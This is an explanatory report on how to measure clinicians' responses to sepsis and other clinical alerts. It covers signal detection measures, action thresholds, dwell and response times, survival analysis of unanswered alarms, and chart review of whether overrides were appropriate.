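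Signal detection theory describes how people sort ambiguous cases into two groups, such as patients who need action and patients who don't. For sepsis alerts, the theory assumes that the clinician forms an impression of how strong the case for action is for each patient. The case seems stronger on average for patients with sepsis than for those without it, but the two groups overlap. The clinician acts when the case seems stronger than a cutoff, called the response criterion.

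The calculation needs two rates:

- Hit rate (H) = true alerts acted on ÷ all true alerts
- False-alarm rate (F) = false alerts acted on ÷ all false alerts

The false alarms here are the clinician's unnecessary actions, not the model's false alerts. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, give the standard formulas for discrimination (d′, pronounced "d prime") and the criterion (c):

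d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the clinician can't tell the groups apart at all, and researchers usually treat 4 as the maximum. The value of c is positive if the clinician is reluctant to act and negative if the clinician is ready to act.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
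|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 108 ÷ 120 = 0.90 | 44 ÷ 880 = 0.05 | 1.28 − (−1.64) = 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Clinician B | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0 | 1.03 |

Few real clinicians are likely to match A's performance. Kostopoulou and colleagues showed 216 general practitioners in England 44 written cases of possible lung cancer, half of which warranted urgent referral under risk-based guidelines. The practitioners' d′ averaged 0.77 and ranged from −0.28 to 1.91. A clinician with a d′ of 0.77 and an override rate of 84.8% would miss about 78 of the 120 true alerts, which is closer to B's result than to A's.

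The researchers also compared these scores with the record of each doctor's practice. Doctors in practices where a higher share of urgent referrals turned out to be cancer had a higher criterion, so they referred fewer patients, but they were no better at telling the cases apart. Similarly, a hospital could misjudge its clinicians if it took a high share of correct actions on sepsis alerts as proof of skill.

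### When the probability justifies acting

Clinician A's 44 unnecessary actions were not necessarily errors, because she had to decide before anyone knew which alerts were true. Pauker and Kassirer set out the usual rule for such decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let p be the probability of sepsis once she has considered the alert and the patient. Let B be the benefit of acting if the patient is septic, and C the cost of acting if he is not. She should act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

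p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives the same formula by comparing the expected losses from treating and not treating. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is fairly unlikely, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, which requires near certainty. English guidelines set the threshold for urgent lung cancer referral at a 3% risk. At exactly that risk, doctors refer about 32 people without cancer for every person who has it.

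The probability of sepsis that justifies acting on an alert depends on the recommended action. Repeating a set of vital signs takes only a few minutes, so it may be worth doing at a probability of 2%. Starting broad-spectrum antibiotics and several liters of fluid requires a higher probability, since both can harm a patient who doesn't need them. If an alert with a PPV of 12% recommends only repeat vital signs, clinicians who know nothing more about the patient should repeat them nearly every time, and an override rate of 88% would be a bad sign. A clinician with perfect knowledge would override alerts at a rate of 1 − PPV, but that rate would be a poor target for anyone else.

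Dutta and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. They used decision curve analysis, which counts the cases a model catches and subtracts a penalty for each false alert, with a larger penalty at higher thresholds. The second Epic version was worth using only at low thresholds, where false alerts do little harm. This supports using it to prompt low-burden responses, such as a nurse's bedside check, rather than automatic treatment.

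Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for testing. The doctor does nothing below one threshold, treats above a second, and gathers more information in between, which an alert log may count as an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. Their most common stated reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. These responses don't show how many clinicians did so, but repeating the measurement is sensible before changing a drug.

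### When a true alert needs no action

The same rule explains why a clinician can be right to override a true alert. *The threshold model revisited* defines B as the difference between how a patient with the disease fares with and without treatment. If the patient is already receiving the right antibiotics, a second order adds nothing, so B is close to zero. The threshold then rises toward 100%, and even an accurate alert doesn't justify another order.

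This was common with the first Epic version. Of the 843 septic patients it identified at Michigan, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and those 183 were under 3% of the patients who set off an alert. In the Houston emergency departments, the median warning time was zero minutes. The second version gives more notice. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

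Other true alerts need no new action because the patient has chosen comfort care or a colleague is already at the bedside. Counting these overrides as misses understates H, and therefore d′. To avoid this, the analyst should define a true alert as one that still called for action when it fired, although the need for action is harder to establish than whether the patient had sepsis.

### Telling fatigue from caution

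*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, a trial protocol, follows van der Sijs in defining alert fatigue as a state in which clinicians unjustifiably override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. In signal detection terms, this is a fall in d′, the ability to distinguish relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. A clinician who only becomes more cautious about acting on alerts has the same d′ but a higher c, the threshold for acting.

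Clinician A's performance could change in several ways, again with 120 true alerts in 1,000.

| Clinician A | d′ | c | True alerts missed | False alerts acted on | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2.93 | 0.18 | 12 | 44 | 85% |
| Demands stronger evidence | 2.93 | 0.68 | 26 | 14 | 89% |
| Leaves 30% of alerts unread, at random | 2.14 | 0.74 | 44 | 31 | 89% |
| Reads every alert but judges less well | 1.50 | 0.18 | 34 | 155 | 76% |

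The override rate rises to 89% in both the second and third rows, but the cautious clinician misses 26 cases while the one who skips alerts misses 44. In the last row, her judgment is worse but her override rate has fallen, because she now acts on many more false alerts. A hospital that used override rates to look for fatigue would conclude that she had improved.

Some increases in c are what a sensible clinician should produce. If both groups of patients follow normal curves of equal width, the best criterion is:

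c = ln[((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (C ÷ B)] ÷ d′

At a PPV of 12%, A's criterion of 0.18 is best for someone who acts once the probability of sepsis passes about 19%. Suppose the hospital lowers its alert cutoff and the PPV halves to 6%. If her d′ and that 19% threshold stay the same, her best criterion rises to 0.44. If she adopts it, her hit rate falls from 90% to 85% and her override rate rises to 92%, though she is no more tired than before. Laboratory work on alarm reliability has examined whether people adjust this way.

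An increase in c is harder to excuse if the PPV and the costs haven't changed, and it may be a sign of desensitization. The analyst has to check that the costs are in fact the same, though. On a night when a nurse has two patients in trouble, every unnecessary check takes time from them, so C is higher and she should respond to fewer alerts.

A fall in d′ is better evidence of fatigue, but d′ can also fall for other reasons. Kostopoulou and colleagues note that discrimination depends on the cases as well as the person judging them. If a hospital moves its alerts to intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal vital signs, d′ may fall on the first day. The most persuasive evidence of fatigue would be a fall in d′ among the same clinicians, judging similar patients with the same alert.

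Collecting that evidence takes a lot of alerts. Each doctor in the lung cancer study judged 22 cases that warranted referral. To see 22 true alerts, a nurse would need about 183 alerts at a PPV of 12% and 550 at a PPV of 4%. Researchers who calculate discrimination from real alerts must also learn what happened to the patients whose alerts clinicians overrode.

### Treating overrides as false alerts

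*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012; reposted as a preprint in 2026) uses override rates as a stand-in for false-alert rates. The researchers built software that compares a patient's care with that of similar past patients and sends an alert when a decision looks unusual, such as leaving out a drug. They trained and tested it on the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, reviewed 222 of its alerts, and an alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful. The share of true alerts ranged from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest.

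The researchers compared their system with drug-safety alerts, which clinicians override 49% to 96% of the time. They assumed that these rates "closely approximate false alert rates", which would make 4% to 51% of drug-safety alerts true, and concluded that their system compared favorably.

The gap between the two rates is easy to write down:

Override rate − share of alerts that are false = PPV × (1 − H) − (1 − PPV) × F

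The override rate equals the share of false alerts only when clinicians override as many true alerts as they accept false ones. For both A and B, the gap is about three percentage points, so assuming the two are equal works quite well even for a clinician who acts at random. The assumption fails when fatigue leads clinicians to override many true alerts and accept few false ones. Suppose half of 1,000 drug alerts are true, and tired physicians act on 200 of the true ones and 25 of the false ones. Their override rate is 77.5%, so the assumption would put the share of true alerts at 22.5% instead of 50%. Underestimating this share makes existing systems look worse and a new system look better by comparison.

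Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue can lead clinicians to override useful alerts, and that their offline test could not account for it. They do not correct for it in the comparison. Their main result is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on the physicians' reviews rather than on overrides. However, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an alert was useful only 59% to 80% of the time.

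### Treating overrides as preferences

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, go further and propose training clinical AI on overrides. Their model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between possible answers. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, Singh and colleagues treat this as a statement that the second action was better for that patient. They sort overrides into five types:

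- Context: the clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- Judgment: the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools.
- Protocol: a local rule takes priority.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

A clinician who closes a recommendation unread because of fatigue has expressed no preference, but the training data could still record one. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without really understanding why. If many overrides were like that, the system would be trained to treat good recommendations as bad and make them less often. Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem in which nobody can accept or override a recommendation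 once the system stops showing it, so no new responses can correct the mistake.

Three proposed safeguards could limit the damage. The first gives more weight to clinicians the system estimates to be more capable, based on how well its current model of good care predicts their choices. Someone who overrides at random would be hard to predict and would count for less. But if most of the staff are tired of the same recommendation and reject it every time, the system may learn to predict their rejections and rate them as highly capable. The estimates are also updated weekly, which is too slow to track fatigue that builds up over one shift.

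The second safeguard removes workflow overrides from the training data. This might also remove some overrides caused by fatigue, if the software could recognize them. The software has to infer the type of each override from the clinician's past behavior, colleagues' choices and any reason given. Reasons can be nearly useless for this. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. Of the few who typed a reason, 68% entered meaningless characters.

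The third safeguard is to check the trained model against patients' later outcomes and reject it if the actions it rates highly are associated with worse outcomes. This is the best protection against fatigue, since ignoring good advice should eventually harm someone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this check needs careful causal analysis, because sicker patients may do badly whatever the clinician chooses, and that records miss many outcomes.

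They designed this approach for chronic disease, where a clinician sees the same patients for months, and they consider one-off responses to sepsis scores much less informative. A hospital that trained a sepsis model on overrides would have few later decisions about the same patient to check each override against.

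## Measuring how quickly clinicians respond

Response times are easier to obtain than measures of discrimination because the record system already stores the time of most clicks and orders. But Ray and colleagues found that systematic reviews rarely report response times.

### Three clocks

Suppose a sepsis alert fires at 2:00 p.m. It appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart at 2:40, and she clicks "Seen" four seconds later. She examines the patient and phones a physician, who orders antibiotics at 3:10. The patient receives the first dose at 3:55. The dwell time is four seconds, and the time to acknowledgment is 40 minutes. The time to action is 70 minutes if the action is the order and 115 minutes if it is the first dose.

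| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | The alert appears on a screen | The clinician closes it | Whether the clinician had time to read it |
| Time to acknowledgment | The alert fires | Someone records having seen it | How long the message takes to reach a person |
| Time to action | The alert fires | A clinician evaluates or treats the patient | Whether care follows soon enough to help |

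Only dwell time is about attention to the message itself. The other two measures are forms of response latency, and they also depend on where the nurse was and what else she had to do.

### Seconds on the screen

In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019), Elias and colleagues timed 1.2 million interruptive alerts at Duke University Health System. The alerts went to 3,796 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants over 17 months. The record system logged when each alert opened and closed, to a tenth of a second. They excluded any dwell time (how long an alert stayed open) over ten minutes, because the clinician had probably left to do something else.

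| | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 2.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67% | 39% |
| Closed in under 4 seconds | 80% | 62% |
| Median viewing time per provider per month | 49 seconds | 28 seconds |

Nearly three quarters of the alerts were inpatient, so clinicians closed about 60% of all alerts in under three seconds. Elias and colleagues concluded that the time alerts take is unlikely to cause alert fatigue, and that interruption probably matters more. Dwell time doesn't include the seconds a physician needs afterwards to remember what she was doing.

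The medians also don't show how unevenly the alerts were distributed. The busiest 5% of providers received 41% of the alerts, an average of 169 alerts and 13 minutes of viewing a month. A hospital looking for fatigue should probably start with these providers, since the typical provider saw only 12 alerts a month.

These figures don't apply well to sepsis alerts. The study left out nurses, who receive many of those alerts. It also left out background alerts, which clinicians can answer whenever they like, because the researchers couldn't time the responses accurately. Responses to a risk score on a dashboard or a banner on the chart are also hard to time accurately.

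Elias and colleagues had to exclude drug interaction alerts as well, but McDaniel and colleagues had already timed nearly 26,000 of those in *Alert dwell time* (2016), which introduced the measure, and found a median of about eight seconds. McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, multiplied that median by estimates of the cost of a physician's time, $108 to $234 an hour, to get $0.24 to $0.52 per alert. They regard much of this cost as lost productivity, because clinicians typically override more than 90% of alerts. But a physician who overrides an alert after spending eight seconds deciding that the interaction is harmless for that patient has used the alert as intended.

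The hourly costs came from Schreiber and colleagues, who also studied how clinicians behaved after a hospital reduced its drug interaction alerts. *Think time* (Schreiber, Gregoire and colleagues, 2017) used "think time" to mean how long a clinician takes to resolve an alert. According to McGreevey and colleagues, the hospital hid the alerts for 18 pairs of drugs, such as warfarin with enoxaparin. That cut the number of interaction alerts by 10.3%, but the override rate remained 96.7%. An unchanged override rate can't show whether clinicians gave the remaining alerts more thought, so a timing measure is useful here. But a shorter think time could mean either that clinicians were less distracted or that they were reading less.

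### Does a fast dismissal mean an unread alert?

Elias and colleagues thought that when clinicians closed an alert in under two seconds, they were often dismissing it out of habit. They acknowledged that some clinicians may have recognized a familiar alert without reading it and chosen a response in that time.

Clinicians can respond usefully to an alert they see only briefly. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* studied an alert for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. When the alert ran silently, 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment. After it became visible, 30% did, although clinicians took a median of only seven seconds to acknowledge it. A quarter of acknowledgments came within about four seconds. The improvement might have come mostly from the clinicians who took longer. To find out, the researchers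 would need to compare prescribing after fast and slow acknowledgments.

A long dwell time doesn't prove careful reading either. The nurse may have turned away to answer a question, and the ten-minute cutoff at Duke would not exclude a three-minute conversation. Dwell time also depends on the design of the alert. Inpatient alerts that needed one click had a median dwell time of just over two seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for those that needed a typed reason or a choice from a menu. A hospital could therefore triple its dwell times by adding a compulsory menu, even if clinicians gave the alerts no more thought. Patient safety alerts stayed open about twice as long as other alerts at Duke, but they were also rarer and more likely to require typing.

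Clinicians can also keep thinking about an alert after they close it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care physicians did after opening 616 noninterruptive alerts. They went straight to the patient's chart after 34% of the alerts, and after 55% of those that recommended a medication. When they didn't go to the chart, the alert stayed open for a median of 15 seconds. With audit logs, analysts can distinguish a physician who closes a sepsis alert in two seconds and then opens the patient's laboratory results from one who closes it and returns to another patient. An eye tracker could show where each physician looked, but only for a few clinicians at a time.

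A minimum plausible reading time gives dwell times a firmer meaning:

Minimum time = (words the clinician must read ÷ words read per second) + time to click

At four words a second, an ordinary reading speed, a 40-word alert takes ten seconds to read. But a clinician who has seen the same alert 50 times needs to read only the patient's name and the risk score, so ten seconds is too high a minimum. If the name and score come to six words and the click takes half a second, the minimum is two seconds. Clinicians closed about a quarter of Duke's inpatient alerts faster than that, although those alerts varied in length. A dwell time below the minimum is good evidence that the clinician didn't take in the new information, while a longer one shows only that they had time to.

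Analysts can also compare a clinician's first exposures to an alert with later ones. During the Duke study, physicians began receiving a new outpatient alert that prompted them to explain a patient's high blood pressure or say what they would do about it. The median dwell time was ten seconds for the first two months, then fell to six and stayed there. This leveling off looks more like learning than desensitization, which should produce a continuing decline. But six seconds was also the median for all outpatient alerts that required a written or menu response, so physicians may have reached the shortest time in which they could fill in the form.

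The monthly medians also combine physicians seeing the alert for the first time with those seeing it for the hundredth. A better analysis would number each physician's exposures and check whether accuracy fell as responses got faster. For a sepsis alert, the analyst should also count exposures per patient. A nurse may close the fourth alert about a man quickly because she has just examined him, and she is still paying attention if she slows down for the first alert about someone new.

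The most informative comparison is between response times for alerts that later proved right and for those that proved wrong. If clinicians spend different amounts of time on the two groups, something in the alert or the patient's condition is probably affecting them. The analyst should compare only overrides, because accepting an alert often takes extra clicks. If a nurse takes a median of five seconds to override alerts that proved wrong but only two to override those that proved right, haste looks like part of the problem. If she takes two seconds for both, the analyst can't tell from the times whether she read the alerts and has to look at her decisions instead.

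### Time to acknowledgment

Hospitals often build rules into an alert that affect how soon someone acknowledges it. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, the system alerted the patient's nurse once a vital sign had been abnormal for ten minutes. If nobody acknowledged the alert, it sent a reminder after 15 minutes and contacted the senior nurse after 30. A median acknowledgement time of 20 minutes on that ward might therefore reflect how well the reminder works. The patient would also have been unwell for 30 minutes by then, because the system sent the alert ten minutes after the vital sign became abnormal.

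Clinicians sometimes acknowledge an alert after the patient has been treated. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* randomly assigned alerts to appear in the record system or go to a pager. Clinicians took a median of 169 minutes to acknowledge alerts in the record system and 102 minutes to acknowledge pages, but the trial was small and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only 60% of the acknowledgments in the record system, and 56% of those for pages, came before staff had completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments. In the other cases, a long delay meant that staff had treated the patient before acknowledging the alert.

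Clinicians eventually acknowledged all 48 alerts in the trial. However, the system had detected possible sepsis in 67 patients, and clinicians had claimed only 46 of them as theirs. The system sent no alerts about the other 21, so the response times don't cover those patients.

Acknowledgment times are more useful when researchers compare kinds of alert. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. As alarms became more frequent, staff slowed down mainly for low-severity ones. The median rose by one second with every 128 additional alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but with only about every five for low-severity alarms. This is what we would expect if busy staff were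 prioritizing sensibly. A general loss of responsiveness should have slowed their response to high-severity alarms more than this.

### Time to action

Studies of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, measure both the time to the clinician's evaluation and the time to the first antibiotic. The evaluation is closer to the response the alert is meant to prompt, especially when most alerts are false.

Studies also differ in when they start timing. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reviewed studies of whether sepsis alerts helped staff complete recommended treatment on time. Of the 22 studies in that analysis, nine started timing at admission, six at triage and only one when the alert fired. Timing from admission is reasonable for measuring how quickly the hospital treats sepsis, but much less useful for measuring how quickly clinicians respond to alerts, because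 if an alert fires three hours after admission, those three hours are counted as part of the response time.

Even measuring response time from the moment of the alert can't show that the alert caused the action. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* compared patients before and after Korean hospitals introduced a predictive model. Among patients with sepsis, the time to stronger antibiotics was 2.6 hours shorter afterwards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The earlier patients provide a useful estimate of how soon staff would have acted without the alerts. However, the researchers didn't measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown whether the staff who acted sooner had seen them.

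### Alerts that nobody answers

Both kinds of response latency can mislead because some alerts never get a response. If staff acknowledge 13% of alerts, the average response time describes only those 13%. An analyst who leaves out the rest may conclude that staff respond quickly, even though they never acknowledge most alerts.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit. They counted a response if a nurse entered within 90 seconds of a critical alarm. When no nurse was already in the room, 26% of alarms got a response. The median response time was 55 seconds, but it covered only alarms answered within the 90-second limit. The median for all alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room must have been longer than 90 seconds, since fewer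 than half had a response by then.

Statisticians call the unanswered alerts censored because the analyst knows only that the response took longer than the time observed. Suppose nurses on a ward receive ten sepsis alerts and answer five, after 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. One patient leaves the ward after 20 minutes with the alert unanswered, and the other four alerts are still unanswered when observation ends at two hours. The average response time for the answered alerts is 24 minutes and the median is 15.

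The Kaplan–Meier method uses all ten. Each time a nurse answers an alert, the analyst multiplies the share still unanswered by the fraction of waiting alerts that remain:

S(t) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over all response times up to t

Here S(t) is the share of alerts still unanswered at time t, d is the number answered at a given moment, and n is the number still waiting just before that moment.

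| Minutes | Waiting (n) | Answered (d) | Share still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 58% × 4/5 = 47% |

The patient who left counts as waiting for the first 20 minutes and then drops out of the calculation. The share of alerts still unanswered first falls below half at 60 minutes, so the median response time is 60 minutes, four times the median for answered alerts alone.

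Suppose the nurses become fatigued and, the next month, never answer the two alerts that had taken them longest. The average response time for answered alerts falls from 24 minutes to 10. A manager watching that average would think the ward had improved. The Kaplan–Meier curve would level off at 70% unanswered, so there would be no median response time.

The method assumes that clinicians would have answered the alerts that drop out at about the same rate as those that remain. This is doubtful if the patient left because he was rushed to intensive care, and it fails if the problem goes away before anyone responds. Half of the low-oxygen alarms in the Dutch unit lasted no more than ten seconds, and the odds that a nurse would respond rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Analysts can treat recovery, transfer or earlier treatment as competing events, and report what share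 of alerts ended in each way by a given time.

### Filming nurses' responses to alarms

Bonafide and colleagues used survival analysis to look for alarm fatigue at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), they filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, with up to six cameras in each room. Reviewers matched the 210 hours of video to the monitors' time stamps and judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it led or should have led to an intervention or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on the general ward.

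The researchers measured response time from when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room until the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modeled response | Ward, modeled response | Ward, observed median | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 90% |
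|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The modeled times come from an accelerated failure-time model, in which each factor multiplies the expected wait. In intensive care, moving from the lowest group to the middle one multiplied the expected wait by about 1.9. On the ward, the observed median was shortest in the highest group, and the slowing appeared among the alarms with the longest waits. A single long absence could account for many of these long waits, because the measured waits for all alarms during it end at the same moment.

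The association fits alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. Slow responses could also cause high alarm counts. If a nurse is delayed with another patient, a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone fixes it. The researchers also dropped 108 alarms that sounded near the end of filming while the nurse was away. Treating them as censored would have kept some potentially long waits in the analysis.

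A larger study in 2017 filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. This time the clock also stopped if a staff member looked at the central monitoring station, according to MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*. The work took about 3,370 staff hours, or six for every hour filmed. With more data, Bonafide and colleagues could include several factors in one model and account for repeated observations of the same patients. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports the adjusted medians:

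| Factor | Response time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal arrhythmia alarm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more patients |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more experience |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

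The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours was no longer associated with response time. Nurses responded more slowly with each hour of their shift, but that could be due to ordinary tiredness or a growing list of tasks. Bonafide and colleagues proposed that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening. For example, a nurse has less reason to hurry when a parent is at the bedside and can call for help.

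*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that nurses responded to those in under a minute on average. The overall median of about ten minutes does not show how well nurses distinguished actionable alarms from the rest. The evidence is slightly circular, because a nurse who arrives quickly has more chance to intervene, and an intervention makes the alarm count as actionable. The reviewers reduced this problem by also counting as actionable the alarms that had deserved an intervention but got none.

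Researchers could make the same comparison for sepsis alerts, but they would need to time responses differently. A nurse can often begin assessing a sepsis alert from a computer down the hall, which a camera in the patient's room would miss. If the alert warns of something likely to happen that evening, she may also reasonably finish giving another patient's medication first. A ten-minute delay may therefore be good care after a sepsis alert, even though it would be dangerous after a cardiac arrest alarm.

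## Chart review of whether overrides were appropriate

A very short response time can suggest that a clinician didn't read an alert, but it can't show whether the decision was wrong. To judge that, a reviewer has to work out from the patient's chart what the clinician could have known. Researchers have done this for thousands of overridden drug-safety alerts. In most of their studies, reviewers judged more than half of the overrides appropriate, though this is weaker evidence against fatigue than it sounds.

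### Drawing the sample and writing the criteria

Reading a chart takes far longer than counting rows in a log, so a team reviews only a sample. For *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, researchers at two hospitals in Riyadh began with a pilot, in which they judged 54 of 92 overrides appropriate, or 59%. They used that share (p) to decide how many charts to read. The standard formula, with a margin of error (e) of 5.5 percentage points, gives the number they chose:

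n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e² = 3.84 × 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 0.055² ≈ 307

Reviewers judged 79.5% of the 307 sampled overrides appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of overrides from most alert types, even though duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts. Rare types would hardly appear otherwise, but the sampling means that 79.5% isn't the hospitals' overall rate. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the figure to about 87%.

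A team can also sample by clinician. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. They included only prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts in three years, and sampled 200 overrides from the 25 who overrode most often and 100 from the others.

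Each type of alert needs its own criteria for judging overrides. A switch from one drug to another is a good reason to override a duplicate-drug warning, but not an allergy warning. Cho and colleagues had six clinicians write criteria that told reviewers to look at the trend in kidney function over six months, then search the notes for evidence supporting the reason the prescriber had entered, then check whether the patient had already tried a substitute drug. The team revised the criteria until reviewers agreed on more than 90% of 50 test cases.

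Reviewers should judge the decision on the record as it stood when the alert fired, which takes some reconstruction. Sometimes even the alert is missing from the chart. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* compared the logged history of 65 overridden alerts with the patients' charts and found that the two matched in 88% of cases, with missing alerts accounting for the mismatches.

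### Two reviewers and a kappa score

Two reviewers normally judge each case separately, then discuss their disagreements and ask a third person about any they can't settle. In McCoy's *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (2010), two kidney specialists at Vanderbilt University Hospital each reviewed 200 patients, including 100 they both reviewed, and a third specialist helped settle disputes.

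Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the matches that reviewers would reach by luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. For a yes-or-no judgment, if one reviewer says yes in a share a of cases and the other in a share b:

Pe = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The Vanderbilt specialists agreed 84.6% of the time on whether an alert was appropriate, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. If each called about 83% of alerts appropriate, they would have agreed on 71.5% by chance, giving a kappa of (0.846 − 0.715) ÷ (1 − 0.715) = 0.46. They agreed 78.1% of the time on whether the clinician's response was appropriate, with a kappa of 0.37. On the scale McCoy used, the first kappa is moderate and the second is fair.

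Studies that review only overrides tend to report much better agreement. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues reported 0.93. Detailed criteria help reviewers apply the same rules, but the rules may still be wrong. In the Cho study, a researcher extracted the relevant information from each chart before the physician reviewed the case, so the two judgments may not have been fully independent.

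Some of the high values are also hard to accept as reported. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) reported a kappa of 0.87 with 88.0% agreement. (This is a different Wong from the one who tested the Epic model.) On a yes-or-no judgment, 88.0% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.76, and because the reviewers judged nearly nine in ten overrides appropriate, the kappa should have been about 0.4. The team may have calculated kappa over more than two categories. If so, the reviewers may not have agreed much better than the Vanderbilt specialists did.

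### Judging the alert and the response separately

McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, proposed that reviewers judge the alert and the clinician's response as two questions. The answers place each case in one of four categories:

- Success: the alert was appropriate and so was the response.
- Provider non-adherence: the alert was appropriate, but the response was not.
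- Justifiable override: the alert was inappropriate, and the clinician was right not to follow it.
- Unintended adverse consequence: the alert was inappropriate, and so was the response, for example because the clinician followed bad advice.

The table applies these categories to the Vanderbilt review and to one from Seoul. The Vanderbilt counts follow from the totals in McCoy's dissertation.

| Category | Vanderbilt, 487 alerts | Seoul, 382 alerts |
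|---|---|---|
| Success | 317 (65%) | 13 (3%) |
| Provider non-adherence | 74 (15%) | 15 (4%) |
| Justifiable override | 88 (18%) | 340 (89%) |
| Unintended adverse consequence | 8 (2%) | 8 (2%) |
| Response undecidable | 0 | 6 (2%) |

The Vanderbilt alerts fired when a blood test suggested that a patient's kidneys were failing while they were taking a drug that might need to be reduced or stopped. Clinicians first deferred 67% of these alerts, which could look like widespread neglect in a log. They eventually changed or stopped the drug in 80% of cases, after a median of 24 hours.

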